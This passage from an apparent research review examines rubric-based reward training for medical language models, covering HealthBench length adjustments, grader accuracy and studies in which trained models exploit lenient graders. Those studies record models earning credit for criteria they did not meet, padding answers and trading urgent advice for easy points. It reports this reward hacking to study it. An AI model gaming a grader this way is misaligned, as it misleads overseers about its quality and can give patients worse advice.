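In the three projects above, a language model checks criteria throughout training. *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead uses rubrics to train a separate reward model. The team, at a medical data company in Shanghai, defined a grid of quality dimensions, clinical situations and medical specialties. Language models wrote questions and criteria to fill the grid, along with good and middling answers. The team made the poor answers by hand, altering them to break one or more criteria, and a language model then scored all the answers.

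The reward model represents each answer as a point in space and each quality dimension as a direction. It is trained to place better answers further along that direction and closer to its axis. During reinforcement learning, it scores each answer on every dimension and adds up the scores, which takes much less computation than checking every criterion.

The resulting model, Shanzhi-M1, started from Qwen3-32B and scored 62.7 on HealthBench and 44.7 on Hard. Jin and colleagues describe the Hard result as an 85% improvement, which implies a starting score of about 24. Three other teams scored Qwen3-32B between 9 and 15 on Hard, so Jin and colleagues may have graded more leniently or run the model differently. They also state that the geometric method clearly beats an ordinary reward model, but give no figures. HealthBench was their only benchmark, so they did not test whether the gains transferred.

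### Examinations and general tests

Zhu and colleagues report that their method raised the average over six medical benchmarks from 46.0 to 51.8. Nearly all of the increase came from one of them, HealthBench Hard. The average of the other five, which include two medical question banks not shown in the table, rose from 53.9 to 54.3. Scores rose by 3.5 points on DiagnosisArena and 0.4 on MedXpertQA but fell by 4.6 on PubMedQA.

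The pattern is similar in Qwen3-32B, which the team trained with the same method. It gained 23.7 points on HealthBench Hard, but its average on the other five medical tests fell from 59.4 to 58.8, and its score on MedXpertQA, a hard medical exam, fell from 22.4 to 17.6. The MedXpertQA drop is worrying, although it comes from a single run.

The 17.4-point gain on GPQA-Diamond looks like the best evidence of transfer, because that exam has an answer key and little connection with HealthBench. The model probably didn't learn much science from its rubrics. It may have learned to work through problems at greater length before answering, which would help more with calculations than with recalling medical facts. Some training prompts were also close to the exam's subject matter, including one about the radiation dose from a neutron source. The larger model gained only 4.9 points on GPQA-Diamond,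 so the effect may be specific to small models with more room to improve.

The IFEval scores make it harder to trust any single row of the table. Consensus rubrics cut the score from 87.3 to 45.3, and tie-breaking raised it from 44.4 to 74.7. But tie-breaking affected only 90 of the run's 15,456 groups of answers, or 0.6%. Because the team trained each version only once, the 30-point gain might come from this rare intervention or from chance differences between runs. The same doubt applies to the 2.6 points that tie-breaking seems to add on HealthBench Hard and, to a lesser extent, to the 6.7 points from consensus.

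## What do OpenAI and other companies report, and how do they correct for answer length?

OpenAI discloses far less about its health training than Baichuan or the research groups. Since April 2026, it has corrected its HealthBench scores for answer length. The correction changes which of its models scores highest and whether the scores show improvement since GPT-5.

### What OpenAI discloses about health training

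When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said the model had improved in three common uses: health, writing and coding. Part of its evidence was a large gain over o3 on HealthBench Hard, reported in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model.

OpenAI also measured three kinds of error, using only criteria that at least two physicians had validated. GPT-5 invented facts in difficult conversations about an eighth as often as o3. Its failures to warn users in possibly urgent situations fell by a similar factor, and OpenAI no longer detected any failures to adapt advice to local conditions. These gains are less likely to come from learning one physician's preferences, but they were still measured on HealthBench.

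OpenAI describes the training much more vaguely. It writes that its models learn through reinforcement learning to think before answering, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. It is more specific about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which it scored in responses and used the score as a reward. It also rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it could not complete an impossible task. It describes no such reward for health.

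OpenAI also does not say in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) or *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) whether it trained the models on rubric rewards for health. The HealthBench scores in all three documents can't show whether it did. Better general reasoning or more medical text could also raise a score, as could instructions in the prompt, as Yang and colleagues found with GPT-5.

OpenAI writes in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) that working with physicians lets it measure progress and improve ChatGPT's responses. This could mean that OpenAI trains on physicians' rubrics, or that it only uses their reviews to choose between versions of a model. Even choosing between versions this way would make HealthBench a less independent test, because OpenAI would tend to keep the versions that score higher on it.

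In the GPT-5 card's discussion of deception, OpenAI acknowledges that reinforcement learning can teach a model to "trick" fallible graders.

### The length adjustment

Baichuan tried to discourage padding during M2's training with a bonus for short answers. OpenAI instead corrects the score afterwards for the extra criteria that a longer answer tends to meet:

Adjusted score = raw score − k × (L − 2,000) / 500

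Here L is the average length of the final answers in characters, and k is the number of points that OpenAI deducts for every 500 characters above 2,000. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate. To estimate k, OpenAI ran several of its own models at different verbosity settings and measured how their scores changed with length.

| Test | Points per 500 characters (k) |
|---|---|
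| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 |
| HealthBench, full | 2.99 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 |

An extra paragraph of 500 characters, or about 80 words, typically adds 3 points on the full benchmark and almost 4 on Hard, but almost nothing on Consensus. As with M2's small lead on Consensus, this could be because scores there are already so high, or because extra text mostly meets one physician's individual criteria.

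The table shows the effect on OpenAI's reasoning models, with figures from the GPT-5.5 and Astra cards.

| Model | Raw HealthBench score | Average length (characters) | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |
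| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score and the lowest adjusted score. Its answers are 2,222 characters over the threshold, so the adjustment subtracts 2.99 × 2,222 / 500 = 13.3 points. It beat GPT-5 by 1.1 points before the adjustment, but its answers were 1,318 characters longer, which by OpenAI's estimate should have added 7.9 points.

Whether OpenAI's models improved on HealthBench in the year after GPT-5 depends on whether scores are adjusted for answer length. Astra's raw score is 6.2 points below GPT-5's, but its adjusted score is 0.6 points above. On HealthBench Hard, the raw score fell from 41.6 to 34.2, while the adjusted score rose from 34.7 to 36.6.

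GPT-5's result on Hard also shows how much a published score can change without any new training. OpenAI reported 46.2 at launch. In April 2026 it recomputed older models' scores with an updated implementation of HealthBench, and GPT-5 scored 41.6 before the length adjustment and 34.7 after it. OpenAI does not say whether the update changed the grader. Baichuan published its scores for M2 and M3 before OpenAI began adjusting for length, so they aren't directly comparable to the adjusted scores.

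The correction is crude in some respects. It subtracts as many points for a useful warning as for padding of the same length. It also assumes that models from other companies would gain as much from extra text as OpenAI's do. The linear formula also can't be accurate at the extremes. A model that returned only blank replies and got a raw score of zero on Hard would have an adjusted score of 15.7. A developer who trained on the adjusted score would need protection against this, like the quality conditions on M2's bonus.

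Answers from Zhu and colleagues' consensus-trained model averaged about 4,500 tokens late in training. At roughly four characters per token, that is 18,000 characters, for which the formula would deduct 125 points on a scale whose maximum is 100. A deduction that large is meaningless as a correction, but it shows that some of the open models in these experiments write answers several times longer than any average OpenAI reports. Their raw scores on Hard are therefore a poor guide to how they would compare with OpenAI's models at equal length.

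OpenAI says in the Astra card that it does not give models the details of the length penalty in their prompts, so a model cannot read the rule there and write to the length that scores best. OpenAI does not say whether length affected the reward in training.

### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026 to test models on clinical work: consulting on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that doctors wrote the conversations and that scoring involved several levels of physician review. About a third of the examples come from doctors looking for the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. A low score therefore doesn't indicate how often a model fails in ordinary use.

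OpenAI also had doctors write answers, with unlimited time and access to the internet. These scored 43.7.

| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 47.0 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 36.1 |

The figures for GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 match OpenAI's length-adjusted scores, so the physicians' score is probably adjusted too. If the physicians' answers averaged fewer than 2,000 characters, the adjustment raised their score.

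Doctors with no time limit earned fewer than half the points on a test that other doctors had helped to score, a result that reflects the rubrics as much as the doctors. The total score does not show why they missed points. Some of the missing points may be real omissions, especially on cases chosen for their difficulty, and others may be for material that a competent doctor would reasonably leave out, as may also have happened on ScanBench.

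The top two rows are 10.9 points apart, although both use GPT-5.4. ChatGPT for Clinicians is a product for medical professionals that can search the medical literature. The Decoder cautions that it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the clinical set-up and how much from the way OpenAI built the benchmark. Either way, a lead this large need not come from training the model on rubrics.

### Do the leaders on HealthBench also lead here?

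OpenAI's cards give HealthBench Professional scores for the same seven models as before.

| Model | Raw score | Average length (characters) | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.0 | 3,616 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.0 | 4,863 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.0 | 3,400 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9 | 3,308 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 | 3,818 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 | 3,228 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.2 | 3,185 | 64.7 |

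Most of the models that lead HealthBench by raw score do not lead HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.1 drops from first to last, and GPT-5.6 Sol rises from last to second. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks is −0.79, where 1 means the orders are identical and −1 means they are opposite.

With length-adjusted scores on both tests, the correlation is 0.61. Astra now ranks first on both and GPT-5.1 last on both, though GPT-5 still falls from second to fifth. Seven models from one company are a small sample, but the results suggest that raw HealthBench scores partly measured verbosity, and that adjusting for length makes them a better guide to performance on clinical tasks.

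Progress is also much clearer on HealthBench Professional, the newer test, than on HealthBench. From GPT-5 to Astra, the adjusted score rose by 18.5 points on HealthBench Professional and by 0.6 on HealthBench. The same is true of the models for everyday chat. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol beats GPT-5.5 Instant by 15.6 points on HealthBench Professional and by 3.6 on HealthBench.

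OpenAI's explanation is that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling", where the remaining differences between strong models no longer mean much. It also reports that gains on HealthBench Professional have been much better at predicting gains on its other, internal held-out tests. That would be the kind of transfer that matters, but OpenAI has not published those tests and doesn't say whether they use rubrics.

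GPT-5's raw score on HealthBench was 6 points higher than Astra's, so the ceiling can't be a simple cap on scores. Higher scores are still possible, but apparently many of the remaining points go to longer answers. It is also possible that OpenAI's recent training concentrated on clinical work, in which case HealthBench Professional would show more progress than a test of ordinary health questions, whether or not HealthBench has a ceiling.

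Comparisons with other companies need more caution. Vellum, an AI software company, lists length-adjusted HealthBench Professional scores of 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, level with GPT-5.6 Sol, and 56.6 for the later Fable 5.1. Both length adjustments use a value of k estimated from OpenAI's models, and neither score shows how Anthropic trained its models for health. Vellum also lists 63.4 for Astra, apparently the score from before OpenAI corrected a misconfigured evaluation. That correction changed the score by 1.3 points, as much as Astra's whole reported gain over GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench.

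### OpenAI's own reviews by physicians

Before releasing ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI also had its physician advisers try the product on 6,924 conversations from their daily work. They rated 99.6% of responses safe and accurate, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*. The same product scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional. Both results can be right, because a safe and accurate answer can still miss many of a rubric's criteria, and the benchmark includes many cases chosen to be hard. But the 99.6% figure has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the product was better than plain GPT-5.4.

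In a later review, doctors wrote responses to representative health conversations, and a separate panel of physicians compared these with responses from GPT-5.5 Instant and older models. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* reports that the panel reviewed 3,500 responses and rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the doctors on criteria including accuracy, communication and completeness. OpenAI also found that the model missed fewer warning signs and more often asked for context it needed.

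This comparison is better evidence than another HealthBench score because physicians did the grading instead of the usual model. They still graded on named criteria, including completeness, and the reported results do not include the length of the doctors' answers. OpenAI chose the conversations, ran the comparison itself and, as Search Engine Journal points out, has not published the results for outside review.

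OpenAI's fact checks are less closely tied to rubrics. In August 2026, it used a grading model with web access to look for factual errors in answers to three sets of prompts, one of which contained difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets, but OpenAI gives no separate figure for the medical questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's HealthBench answers were shorter than its predecessor's and had higher raw scores, so the improvement on OpenAI's own tests does not seem to have come from writing more.

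## Do the gains survive stricter graders and graders without a rubric?

Gains from rubric training can survive a stricter grader if the training grader was accurate. But when judges compare whole medical answers without a rubric, they tend to prefer the ones the model gave before that training. The most direct evidence comes from a May 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI. They replaced the training grader with three stronger models that used the same rubrics, then had those models compare answers without the rubrics.

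### A weak grader and a strong one

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, twice on medical questions and twice on science questions. The 12,519 medical training questions had machine-written rubrics from the RubricHub collection. For each subject, GPT-4o-mini graded one run and GPT-OSS-120B graded the other, with all other settings the same. GPT-4o-mini is a realistic choice for the weak grader because it is cheap and Gunjal and colleagues had used it for their medical experiments.

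The outside grader was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, the team had several candidate graders judge the base model's answers to 1,000 medical questions and compared their verdicts with the panel's majority vote.

| Grader | Verdicts that match the panel's | Accepts what the panel rejects | Rejects what the panel accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
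| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |

The last row matters for InfiMed-ORBIT, which Wang and colleagues trained with a Qwen3-30B grader. If their grader was as lenient as this one, the model received a lot of unearned credit. But a different prompt could have made their grader stricter, and the model's gain on HealthBench Hard was large when graded by GPT-4.1.

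### The exploitation rate

A rising reward can come from better answers, grading errors or both. To separate these causes, Mahmoud and colleagues ran each model on the same 300 test questions every 25 training steps. They looked only at newly credited criteria, which the training grader had marked as not met at the previous checkpoint and now marked as met.

Exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

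Suppose at step 75 the grader gives the model no credit for its answer to the man with the tight chest. At step 100 the grader credits three criteria: urging emergency care (10 points), asking when the symptoms began (5) and suggesting rest (3). All three panel members reject the second criterion, because the answer uses the word "sudden" but never asks when the symptoms began. One member rejects the third criterion, but the other two accept it, so it does not count as an error. The exploitation rate is 5 of the 18 newly credited points, or 28%.

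During training, the medical rate rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong grader, with no upward trend. In science, the rate rose from 63% to 75% with the weak grader and stayed between 19% and 28% with the strong one. The problem also occurred in larger models. When the team repeated the weak-grader medical run with the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

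The 65% rate leaves out criteria that the model was already meeting, so it does not mean that 65% of the model's score was false. Once a model stops improving, many new credits probably come from verdicts that flip between checkpoints, and a careless grader will produce more of these flips. The panel's reward for the weak medical run rose from 0.246 to a high of 0.379 and ended at 0.360, so the run kept most of the improvement that the panel recognised, even as the new credits became less reliable.

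Mahmoud and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, because one panel member's acceptance is enough to clear a criterion. That would be right if the panel were usually too lenient when it erred, but there is evidence that strong models can be too strict. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met than either of two groups of physicians did. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three model judges were also stricter than human experts in judging whether answers met criteria. Physicians might therefore accept some of the credits that the panel rejected.

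The team also checked the graders against medical experts, using macro-F1, which averages a grader's performance on "met" and "not met" verdicts. The strong training grader, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2, within the panel members' range of 79.7 to 80.9, and the weak one, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3. Two experts scored 81.3 against each other in *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning. The panel members also agreed on at least 95% of verdicts, but models can share mistakes. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports a way of clarifying rubrics that made model judges agree more with each other but not with humans.

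Another gap in the expert check is that it used answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not trained against these graders. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of grading errors in reinforcement learning, describes non-medical training runs in which the model also learned to fool the stronger outside judge. The contrast between the two medical runs is therefore more reliable than either exploitation rate alone, since the same panel judged both.

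### The HealthBench check

The team also tested the medical models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The training reward used neither GPT-4.1 nor HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, so this test was more independent than any in the first open experiments.

| Training step | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
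| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The weak-grader run peaked at step 200 and then declined, although its reward from the training grader kept rising almost to the end. Mahmoud and colleagues write that the run lost 25% of its gain, but their own scores show a loss of 19% (0.015 of 0.078). They also write that the strong-grader run kept improving through the final checkpoint, but it levelled off after step 350. Neither discrepancy changes the main result. The strong-grader run ended with a gain of 0.102, close to its peak, compared with 0.063 for the weak-grader run.

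Longer answers could account for much of this gain, even though it held up under new rubrics and a new grader. In a separate HealthBench evaluation, apparently of the strong-grader run, the average answer grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. OpenAI's length adjustment would reduce the gain there from 9.6 to 1.4 points on a 100-point scale, though the adjustment may not suit a small Qwen model.

### Three kinds of grading error

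To learn how the graders went wrong, the team collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 read both sides' explanations and described each failure in one sentence, leaving out the subject matter. A smaller model then sorted the sentences. The examples below are invented, because the published sentences contain no medical details.

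| Kind of error | Share | Criterion | What the grader accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | Asks when the pain began and whether it spreads to the arm | A question about when it began |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Tells the patient not to drive himself to hospital | "Call an ambulance" |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | Names a tear in the aorta as a possible cause | "Other heart problems" |

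A model can exploit all three without inventing anything, just by mentioning the right subjects and letting the grader fill in what is missing. A simple fix for partial credit may be to split compound criteria before training.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect a general difficulty in checking rubrics. The method may also have contributed to the similarity. GPT-5.4 was on the panel that had rejected the criteria, and it was instructed to explain why the training grader had wrongly accepted them, with no option to answer that the training grader was right.

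### A stopping signal without an outside grader

Checking every criterion with three large models is expensive, so the team looked for a cheaper sign that training had stopped helping. Their metric, the self-internalization gap, is based on log-probabilities, which measure how much probability a model assigns to each token of a text.

1. The model writes ten answers to each of 300 questions with the rubric in its prompt.
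2. It calculates the average log-probability per token of each answer with the rubric still in the prompt.
3. It calculates the same average for the same answer with only the question in the prompt.
4. The gap is the second average minus the first, averaged over all the answers.

Suppose an answer's tokens have an average log-probability of −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, a gap of −0.3. If training raises the average without the rubric to −0.6 and leaves the other unchanged, the gap narrows to −0.1. The model has then become more likely to write, without the rubric, the kind of answer it would write with it.

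In all four runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's reward (0.91 to 0.97). In the weak-grader medical run, the gap and the panel's reward both peaked at step 250. But using the gap to choose when to stop had only a modest practical benefit. Across the three model sizes, stopping at the gap's peak gave a panel reward at most 0.13% below the best achievable, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below when relying on the training grader's reward.

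The untrained medical model earned a panel reward of 0.753 with the rubric in its prompt, about twice the highest reward that the weak-grader run reached without the rubric. The rubrics contain many specific facts, so the prompt included part of the answer. But the model could evidently already follow most of the criteria once it knew them.

The gap does not measure whether following the rubric is a good idea. In the strong-grader medical run, the gap kept narrowing through the last checkpoint, yet the resulting model lost the comparison without a rubric.

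### The reversal without a rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to 500 questions from the base model and the final strong-grader medical model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it judged with the rubrics, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when it judged without them. The two methods often disagreed on the same question. On 304 of the 432 questions where both produced a clear winner, the trained model won with the rubric and the base model won the majority vote without it.

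Without the rubric, each judge saw the two answers in both orders and rated them from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The last column gives the results of the same comparison on HealthBench.

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
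| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The fall in overall quality is the average over the three judges. Elsewhere the paper reports a fall of 0.95, in a comparison of training runs that seems to rely on GPT-5.4 alone. In that comparison, the medical model trained with the weak grader fell by 2.26, so a better grader more than halved the decline. The science models fell by 1.65 with the weak grader and 0.31 with the strong one.

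The reversal was much smaller on HealthBench. Among the 718 conversations with a clear winner under both methods, the rubric-based majority preferred the trained model on 68% and the rubric-free majority preferred the base model on 57%. The difference in length was also smaller on HealthBench, where the trained model's answers were 1.7 times as long as the base model's, compared with 2.8 times on questions like those used in training.

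Conciseness is partly a matter of taste, so the lower rating for factual correctness is more serious, but that rating also depends partly on length. The judges were instructed to rate answers by their number of false claims, giving a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four. An answer with 20 claims, one of them false, would get a 5, while an answer with 60 claims and the same error rate would have three false claims and get a 3. When the team followed individual questions through training, higher scores on the content listed in the rubrics were associated with more false claims but not with a higher share of false claims. The model may therefore have become no less accurate per statement, although a patient reading one of its answers would still see more false statements than before.

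### What the rubrics paid for

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics themselves caused the reversal. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics as presence-based or absence-based. Presence-based criteria reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, while absence-based criteria require it to avoid something, such as errors or invented details.

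Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. During training, the share of presence-based criteria the model met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Specific factual statements, the largest category and a harder one, rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

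This imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric writer can list what a good answer should mention but cannot foresee every way an answer might mislead or ramble. Grading may also be less reliable on criteria that reward wanted content than on those that penalize unwanted content. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, GPT-5's agreement with physicians was 0.768 on positive criteria and 0.920 on negative ones, where 1 is perfect agreement.

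HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to absence-based criteria, and quality fell less there. That fits the explanation but does not prove it, since the questions and answer lengths also differed. In the study, meeting more presence-based criteria was associated with longer answers and more false claims. Showing cause would require changing the balance of criteria and retraining, which the team leaves for future work. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead attributes the loss to how rewards add up the criteria.

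### Does a rubric-free judge deserve more trust?

Judges that compare two answers are known to be sensitive to the order of the answers, to reward length and to favour their own writing, as *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) points out. None of these biases readily explains the reversal. Mahmoud and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, and the usual bias towards length would have helped the trained model. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference in medicine both with and without a rubric, but both answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison came from versions of Qwen.

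The judges' instructions are a more likely source of bias. The team asked the judges to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it amounts to a short general rubric aimed at the faults the team suspected. "Rubric-free" therefore means only that the judges did not see the question-specific criteria. The team does not report which answers the same judges prefer when simply asked which is better.

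Evidence from law supports comparing answers in pairs over scoring them with a rubric. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and practising lawyers judged them by both methods. The lawyers' pairwise choices had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for their rubric scores. Comparisons also worked better for model graders. But *SoK* (2026), a review of how to grade legal answers, objects that the three levels differed on every quality at once. The experiment did not test how judges weigh gains on some qualities against losses on others, which they had to do for Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model because it improved on completeness but got worse on most other qualities.

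Other studies favour rubrics. For *LiveMedBench*, a benchmark of real medical cases, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) compared model graders with two physicians on 50 cases. The physicians' scores correlated at 0.54 with those of a grader that had a rubric and at 0.26 with those of a grader without one, and the second correlation was not statistically significant. The physicians also checked answers against the rubric, and if their scores came from that exercise, the comparison favoured the grader that used the same criteria. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) avoids this problem by using people's choices between pairs of search results. A model matched those choices 79.3% of the time with a rubric and 68.7% without one. Without negative criteria, which are scarce in RubricHub, the rubric's figure fell to 72.8%, so more than half of its advantage depended on them.

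Even strong models don't always prefer the answer that experts prefer overall. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the majority of three human experts on 75.3% of comparisons, while the majority vote of three model judges agreed on only 69.2%. A panel can therefore agree with experts less often than its best member does. Mahmoud and colleagues had no physicians compare the two models' answers, so we don't know how often doctors would have agreed with their panel.

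Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each model only once. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports three medical training runs of a different model, Qwen3-4B, that differed only in their random seed. Two judges compared the trained and untrained models' answers without a rubric, again with instructions to consider unnecessary length. When ties and inconsistent verdicts were excluded, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in 65.7% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 93.6%. The medical reversal is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, though its size depends heavily on the judge.

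In science, the same two judges compared identical answers and reached opposite conclusions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in only 1.2% of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%. The trained model's answers were more complete and more repetitive, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the extra content worth the length. Agreement between judges is important because a developer who used only one of these two could have reported either a clear success or a clear failure. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical comparison, all three panel members preferred the base model, on between 68% and 73% of questions.

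## Why can the rubric score rise while the answers get worse?

When a reward is a weighted sum, a model can make up for missing an urgent point by covering several easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) argues that this is why medical models can gain points and still give worse answers. Keeping the criteria fixed and changing only how the verdicts became a reward recovered about a third of the lost quality. Something else must explain the rest, perhaps in part the missing penalties that Mahmoud and colleagues blamed for a similar reversal.

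### Coverage and appropriateness

The team trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical questions from RubricHub, whose rubrics have around 30 criteria each. Doubao-mini, a small model from ByteDance, was the training grader. Each run lasted 300 steps, and the team repeated the main runs with three random seeds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then scored every model on HealthBench in two ways:

- Coverage is the score on the criteria that physicians wrote for one particular conversation.
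- Appropriateness is the score on the consensus criteria, the shared list of 34 behaviours on which physicians agreed.

Standard training, with a weighted sum as the reward, raised the 4B model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The 8B model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the decline came early; when the team repeated the 4B runs and tested them on 300 conversations, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps.

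The paper treats coverage as what training optimises, but the reward included no HealthBench criteria. The coverage gain also appeared on rubrics written by other authors and under an outside grader, so it would count as transfer by most standards in this field. Yet as coverage rose, scores collapsed on the criteria that physicians had agreed were important.

One HealthBench user writes only "My baby has a fever." Two consensus criteria apply, worth 5 points each. The first requires an answer to recommend care with suitable urgency, without causing alarm or surrounding the referral with so much text that it distracts the parent. The second requires it to ask for the facts that decide whether this is an emergency, or to give advice for each likely situation. After standard training, the model replied with 10,890 characters, about 1,700 words, and met neither criterion.

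The urgent advice may still have been in the answer. In another of the paper's examples, the instruction to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters. The paper does not report how often the trained model left out the key advice and how often it only put it late in the answer.

### How easy points make up for an urgent one

One RubricHub question comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its rubric has 32 criteria, including these four:

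- 10 points for listing urgent warning signs
- 9 for not giving a single certain diagnosis
- 8 for stating that the pain followed a car accident
- 7 for describing whiplash or a strained neck muscle

An answer that only lists the warning signs earns 10 of these 34 points, while one that omits them but meets the other three criteria earns 24. Eight of those 24 points are for repeating what the patient has just said, which even a small model can do every time. Choosing the right warning signs takes medical judgement that the model may lack. Training on the total score therefore improves the easy parts of the answer fastest.

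The remedy that the paper tests is to put criteria into groups and give credit for a group only if the answer meets all of its criteria:

Grouped reward = weight of the groups that hold completely / weight of all groups

In the earlier example of the man with the tight chest, one group of criteria might contain urging emergency care (10 points) and not recommending the needless drug (6), and another might contain asking when the symptoms began (5) and suggesting rest (3).

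| Answer | Two-sided sum | GRPO advantage | Grouped reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: urges emergency care | 0.67 | 0.93 | 16/24 = 0.67 | 1.22 |
| B: asks when symptoms began, suggests rest | 0.58 | 0.46 | 8/24 = 0.33 | 0 |
| Empty | 0.25 | −1.39 | 0 | −1.22 |

With the sum, training reinforces answer B, although it never mentions an emergency. With these groups it no longer does.

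Grouping also changes how much reward the model gains from improving on each criterion. If the model meets the criteria in a group independently of one another, the reward for improving on one criterion is the group's total weight multiplied by the chance of meeting all the others. Suppose the model urges emergency care in 20% of its answers and avoids the drug in 90%. Improving at avoiding the drug then earns 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 points, compared with 6 when the criteria are scored separately and summed. Improving at urging emergency care earns 0.9 × 16 = 14.4 points, compared with 10.

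Other researchers have made similar objections to the sum. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) warns that good performance on additional criteria can offset failures on essential ones. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) objects that a sum ignores how criteria depend on each other. Zheng and colleagues point out that an average can reward an answer that lacks key safety checks, which is a problem for benchmarks as well as training.

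### What the reward pays for before training

If the sum gives too much reward for easy points, this should be visible without any training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions in several ways and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. In the table, ProRubric is the paper's own method, which rewrites the groups and adds penalties to them.

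| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
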